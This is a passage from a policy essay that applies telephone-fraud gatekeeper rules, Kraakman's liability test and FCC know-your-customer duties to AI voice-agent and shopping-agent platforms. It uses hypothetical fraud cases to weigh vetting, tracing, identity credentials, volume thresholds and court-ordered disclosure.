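The phone company can still look for warning signs. The FCC asks whether phone companies should find out how high-volume customers plan to use the service and which internet address their calls will come from. It also expects them to notice when an American business starts calling from a foreign address, or when a dormant account suddenly becomes busy. The phone company could drop calls that displayed the bank's number, but the operator could rent an ordinary number instead. If the phone company cut off the whole platform by mistake, thousands of patients might miss their appointment reminders.

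The terminating phone company sees the calls reach its own subscribers and can block them or label them as spam. The operator can't avoid this company but can spread the calls over several days and many numbers. A false alarm might make a subscriber miss a real warning from their bank. Listening to the calls would reveal more, but *One Size Fits All?* (2025) reports that language models used to spot scams from transcripts miss scams, invent details and are less accurate when they warn quickly. Software would also have to monitor everyone's private conversations.

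The bank sees a login from a new device, a higher transfer limit and a payment to an unfamiliar account, but not the call. It can hold the money, though a false alarm could delay the deposit on a house. The operator has to get past the victim's bank, but could make the bank's job harder by persuading victims to approve the payments themselves on their usual phones.

### Who passes Kraakman's test

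Kraakman's first condition for gatekeeper liability is that penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer. In this example, that condition holds for every company if the operator is abroad and uses a false name. Whether his other conditions hold depends on the company.

| Company | Is its own incentive too weak? | Can it prevent the fraud reliably? | Can it detect the fraud at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
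| Model provider | Partly, though a scandal would hurt it | No, because another model would do | Not if it must judge every conversation |
| Voice-agent platform | Yes, the operator is a paying customer | Partly, because the operator could go elsewhere | Yes, with one review per campaign |
| Originating phone company | Yes, it earns money from the calls | Partly, because the operator needs one but can try many | Yes for identity and number checks, less so behind a platform |
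| Terminating phone company | Partly, though subscribers complain | Partly, because it sees only patterns | Yes for patterns, no for listening |
| Bank | Depends on who bears the loss | Often, because it can hold the payment | Yes, it already monitors payments |

The voice-agent platform is therefore the best candidate for a duty to vet operators and review their campaigns. A duty on the model provider to judge each conversation fails the test, but a duty to keep records and answer trace requests would still make sense, because tracing does not depend on preventing the first call.

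American law mostly focuses on the business behind a call rather than the platform. SignalWire, which sells calling software, tells customers that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act applies to whoever a call is made for, and that each unlawful call can cost $500, or $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Retell AI's *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound* (2026) makes the same point using a lawsuit against Mortgage One, a lender that used an AI voice agent to make sales calls. Both companies sell calling tools, so this reading benefits them. Focusing on the business behind a call also works only if that business can be found.

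A platform might also count as a phone company. The FCC quotes a commenter who concluded it was unclear whether the call-signing rules applied to a company whose software lets medical offices schedule reminder calls. The FCC has proposed a new category, the "initiating provider", for companies that resell phone service directly to callers. A voice-agent platform that bundles phone service with its software would probably fit this definition, but one that lets customers connect their own phone accounts might not.

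State attorneys general have already interpreted "voice provider" broadly. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *AGs Target Voice Providers in Coordinated Robocall Enforcement Sweep*, the 37 companies they warned about illegal robocalls in August 2025 included DigitalOcean, which is best known for renting out cloud servers.

The classification would make a large financial difference. At a hypothetical price of ten cents a minute, the bank impersonator's 20,000 calls would earn the platform $6,000. The FCC has proposed a base penalty of $2,500 per call for an originating provider that fails to know its customers, or $50 million for the whole campaign. Only a platform covered by those rules would face the penalty, and it might never be able to pay.

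### An agent that never makes a call

Suppose an operator has a list of stolen passwords, and an agent uses them to log in to people's accounts at an online shop, change the delivery addresses and order phones.

The model provider would see the instructions and the pages the agent read. The agent platform would know the operator's account and, if it ran the browser, which sites the agent visited. Either could refuse service, but the operator could replace both with an open-weight model and free software. A false alarm would interrupt honest shopping, which is usually less serious than blocking a bank's warning.

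An agent's requests might leave from a rented cloud machine or a home connection, and the companies that provide these have much weaker duties than phone companies. They do not have to vouch for the sender or answer a traceback request within 24 hours, and encryption hides the pages from them. The operator's checks cannot replace the shop's own. The shop could require a second proof of identity before changing an address, though that would annoy some honest customers and lose a few sales.

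Kraakman's conditions again favour vetting by the platform and a duty on the shop to protect its accounts. But if the operator builds the agent at home, no company fills the originating phone company's role of providing a second check.

### No shared numbers and no single network

A regulator can control phone companies partly because they need phone numbers. The FCC relies on its authority over the American numbering system to set rules even for companies that are not common carriers. Agents don't need anything similar from a public authority. They use internet addresses and domain names, which an operator can rent almost anywhere.

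A regulator also has no single network from which it could remove an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. Phone companies resemble the second group, because they have agreed rules and a regulator that can expel them. The voice agent's calls enter the phone network, but the shopping agent operates only on the open internet.

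Identifying a single agent can be difficult. AI Frontiers notes that someone can copy an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another, and that an identity system might have to handle agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. It is simpler to attach duties to the accounts that pay for agents.

An operator can also divide a task between providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The bank impersonator could use one provider's model to sort a stolen customer list, another's to write the script and a third's to talk to victims. The first two jobs might look like ordinary office work. A phone call can also pass through several companies, but each handles the same call and can name the company that passed it on.

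Srinivasan (2026) also notes that when an agent calls on another company's agent during a task, the business that deployed the first agent may not know that the second was involved. A California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defence that the AI did it, but according to Srinivasan, the law does not specify which company cannot use that defence when three companies' systems interact.

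A model provider, unlike a phone company, can read a customer's request, but either a clinic or an identity thief could ask it to phone 500 people and confirm their dates of birth. Many phone rules avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to judge a caller's purpose. A company can check whether a number is valid or whether a trace request was answered. Similarly, AI companies might have to verify that the account holder exists, confirm that any bank named in a call agreed to the use of its name, and keep records.

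### Proposals for identifying the people behind agents

Chan and colleagues propose identity tags for agents' internet calls, which they compare to car licence plates that a registry links to drivers. The tags would help investigators find the bank impersonator if someone had checked the operator's identity and nobody had removed the tag.

They also propose agent IDs, which could link the helper agents in a divided task to the agent that created them. This would help with a task spread across several providers only if every provider recorded the same ID. Another suggestion is a separate channel for agents, which a website could close during an attack while people continued to use the normal one. However, fraudsters would have a strong incentive to send their agents through the normal channel.

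An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance that divides identification work among companies. Model developers provide verifiable information about their models. Agent developers build the system that issues credentials, which show who authorised an agent and what it may do. The organisations that use agents manage those credentials, and cloud companies tie them to a particular computing environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. This sensibly gives most of the identification work to companies close to the operator. But the guidance is voluntary, so a careless voice-agent platform could ignore it.

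Most proposals for compulsory checks borrow from banking rather than telephony. The World Economic Forum's "Know Your Agent" proposal (2026) is based on banks' customer checks. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further, proposing duties for both sides of a transaction. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to be registered and present credentials, and businesses would have to verify them. People acting for themselves would face no new checks. That exemption protects ordinary shoppers, but it also gives whoever runs an unregistered agent a reason to pass it off as a person.

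*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how a business could check what a customer has authorised an agent to do. The agent would carry a credential listing its permissions, which the business could verify without contacting anyone. If the agent asked for something outside the list, the business would refuse or refer the request to the customer. This would help when an honest customer's agent goes wrong. It would stop the thief with stolen passwords only if the shop also protected its ordinary login page.

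Someone still has to decide whose identity to check. *SoK* (2026), which examines agents that make payments, asks whether the "customer" is the person who deploys the agent, the model provider or the developer of the software framework. For the bank impersonator, it should be the operator, but it is less obvious who should do the checking. The FCC declined to let phone companies rely on customer checks done by others because it feared creating a loophole. If the same rule applied to AI companies, an operator might have to give identity documents to the platform, the phone company and the model provider, and a thief could steal them from any of the three. It would be better for each company to vet its direct customers, and for the platform to be responsible for the operators it admits.

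A Senate bill, S. 5051, would extend a different phone-company duty to certain online platforms, the duty to let others use the network. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these platforms would have to let users give their access rights to AI agents and let registered agents work on their services. Agent suppliers would register with the FTC and certify that they met duties on privacy, data use and cybersecurity. If registration involved as little checking as the FCC's database of phone companies, websites might have to admit agents that nobody had properly vetted. Congress would then need to let websites block suspicious agents in good faith, much as the FCC had to do for phone companies.

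### Should these duties be compulsory?

Competition is a good reason to make these duties compulsory. A voice-agent platform that checks what a customer tells it may lose that customer to one that doesn't, just as a strict originating phone company may. A tracing system also needs answers from companies that would prefer not to give them. *How to Count AIs* similarly points out that not every developer will train its models to identify themselves, and that users may find ways around this training.

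Rules work mainly on companies within a regulator's reach. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that existing measures have reduced some kinds of caller ID spoofing but have not fully stopped scam calls, particularly those from overseas or from resold numbers. AI rules would have the same weakness, and they could not reach a model run on a private computer at all. This limit is a strong objection to promises that customer checks will end agent fraud. It is a weaker objection to a duty to answer trace requests, which would still help trace the many operators who choose a commercial service for convenience.

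Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that the technology is changing too quickly for detailed laws. A rule that required today's format for signed web requests might be obsolete before it took effect. Companies may also adopt identity checks because customers want them. Chan and colleagues give the example of ride-sharing passengers, who are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the company has verified the driver.

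Governments could encourage adoption through their own spending. An article on CircleID suggests they buy AI services only through a protocol that meets minimum safety requirements, and apply the same condition to services that children can use. Its author has written such a protocol and so has a stake in the idea. The condition for children's services would amount to a legal duty for any company that wanted to serve children.

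But a voluntary badge can attract untrustworthy companies. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A fraudulent voice-agent platform would have a similar reason to seek a certificate that is easy to get.

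Some people would instead leave stopping abuse to the phone companies, banks and websites that receive the traffic. The operator cannot avoid them, and they can block a call or hold a payment without anyone reading every customer's conversations with an AI model. Mailbox providers did most of the spam-fighting this way.

This approach leaves victims exposed for longer. Even if the bank stopped every payment, 20,000 people might still get a frightening call. The approach also suits large companies better than small ones, because a small shop cannot impose rules on agent platforms the way Gmail does with bulk senders. None of the receivers can identify the operator without help from a company that holds the account.

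### Exemptions for small companies and light users

Checking every operator's identity would be excessive, because most will never phone 20,000 people. The checks could apply only to heavy users, but "heavy" would need a definition. The FCC has so far let phone companies decide what counts as high volume.

If the law required extra checks for anyone making more than 500 automated calls a day, the bank impersonator could avoid them by opening 50 accounts and making 400 calls from each, reaching 20,000 people in one day. The phone company might see only the platform's combined traffic, but the platform could notice that all 50 accounts used the same instructions or payment card. The threshold should therefore apply to the total calls from linked accounts, just as Gmail's applies to the total mail from a domain and its subdomains.

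A volume limit would do little to stop the shop fraud, where a single order can cause a large loss. For that kind of agent, the trigger should be a risky action, such as changing a delivery address or sending money.

Exempting small AI companies would attract fraudsters to them, as the state attorneys general warned about exempting small phone companies. Small platforms could have simpler paperwork, but they should still have to identify high-risk operators and answer trace requests.

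### Revealing an operator only by court order

*Private Again* (2026) argues that agents can let people buy things anonymously again, which makes it harder for sellers to discriminate against them. Making every agent identify itself would remove that benefit, while exempting agents from identity rules altogether would make them useful for money laundering. The paper suggests that agent providers could keep records and release them only with a judge's permission.

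In the bank impersonation case, the platform could stop the calls immediately, so waiting for a judge would not matter much to people who had not yet been called. The delay could matter to someone whose money was moving between accounts, so the law might need a faster emergency procedure, with a judge reviewing the decision afterwards.

The platform would also need to know how long to keep the records. The FCC has asked whether phone companies should keep identity records for four years after a customer leaves, to match the time limit for some robocall penalties. That might be reasonable for an operator's name and address. Keeping every conversation that long would be much harder to justify, since the recordings would include thousands of people who never signed up with the platform.
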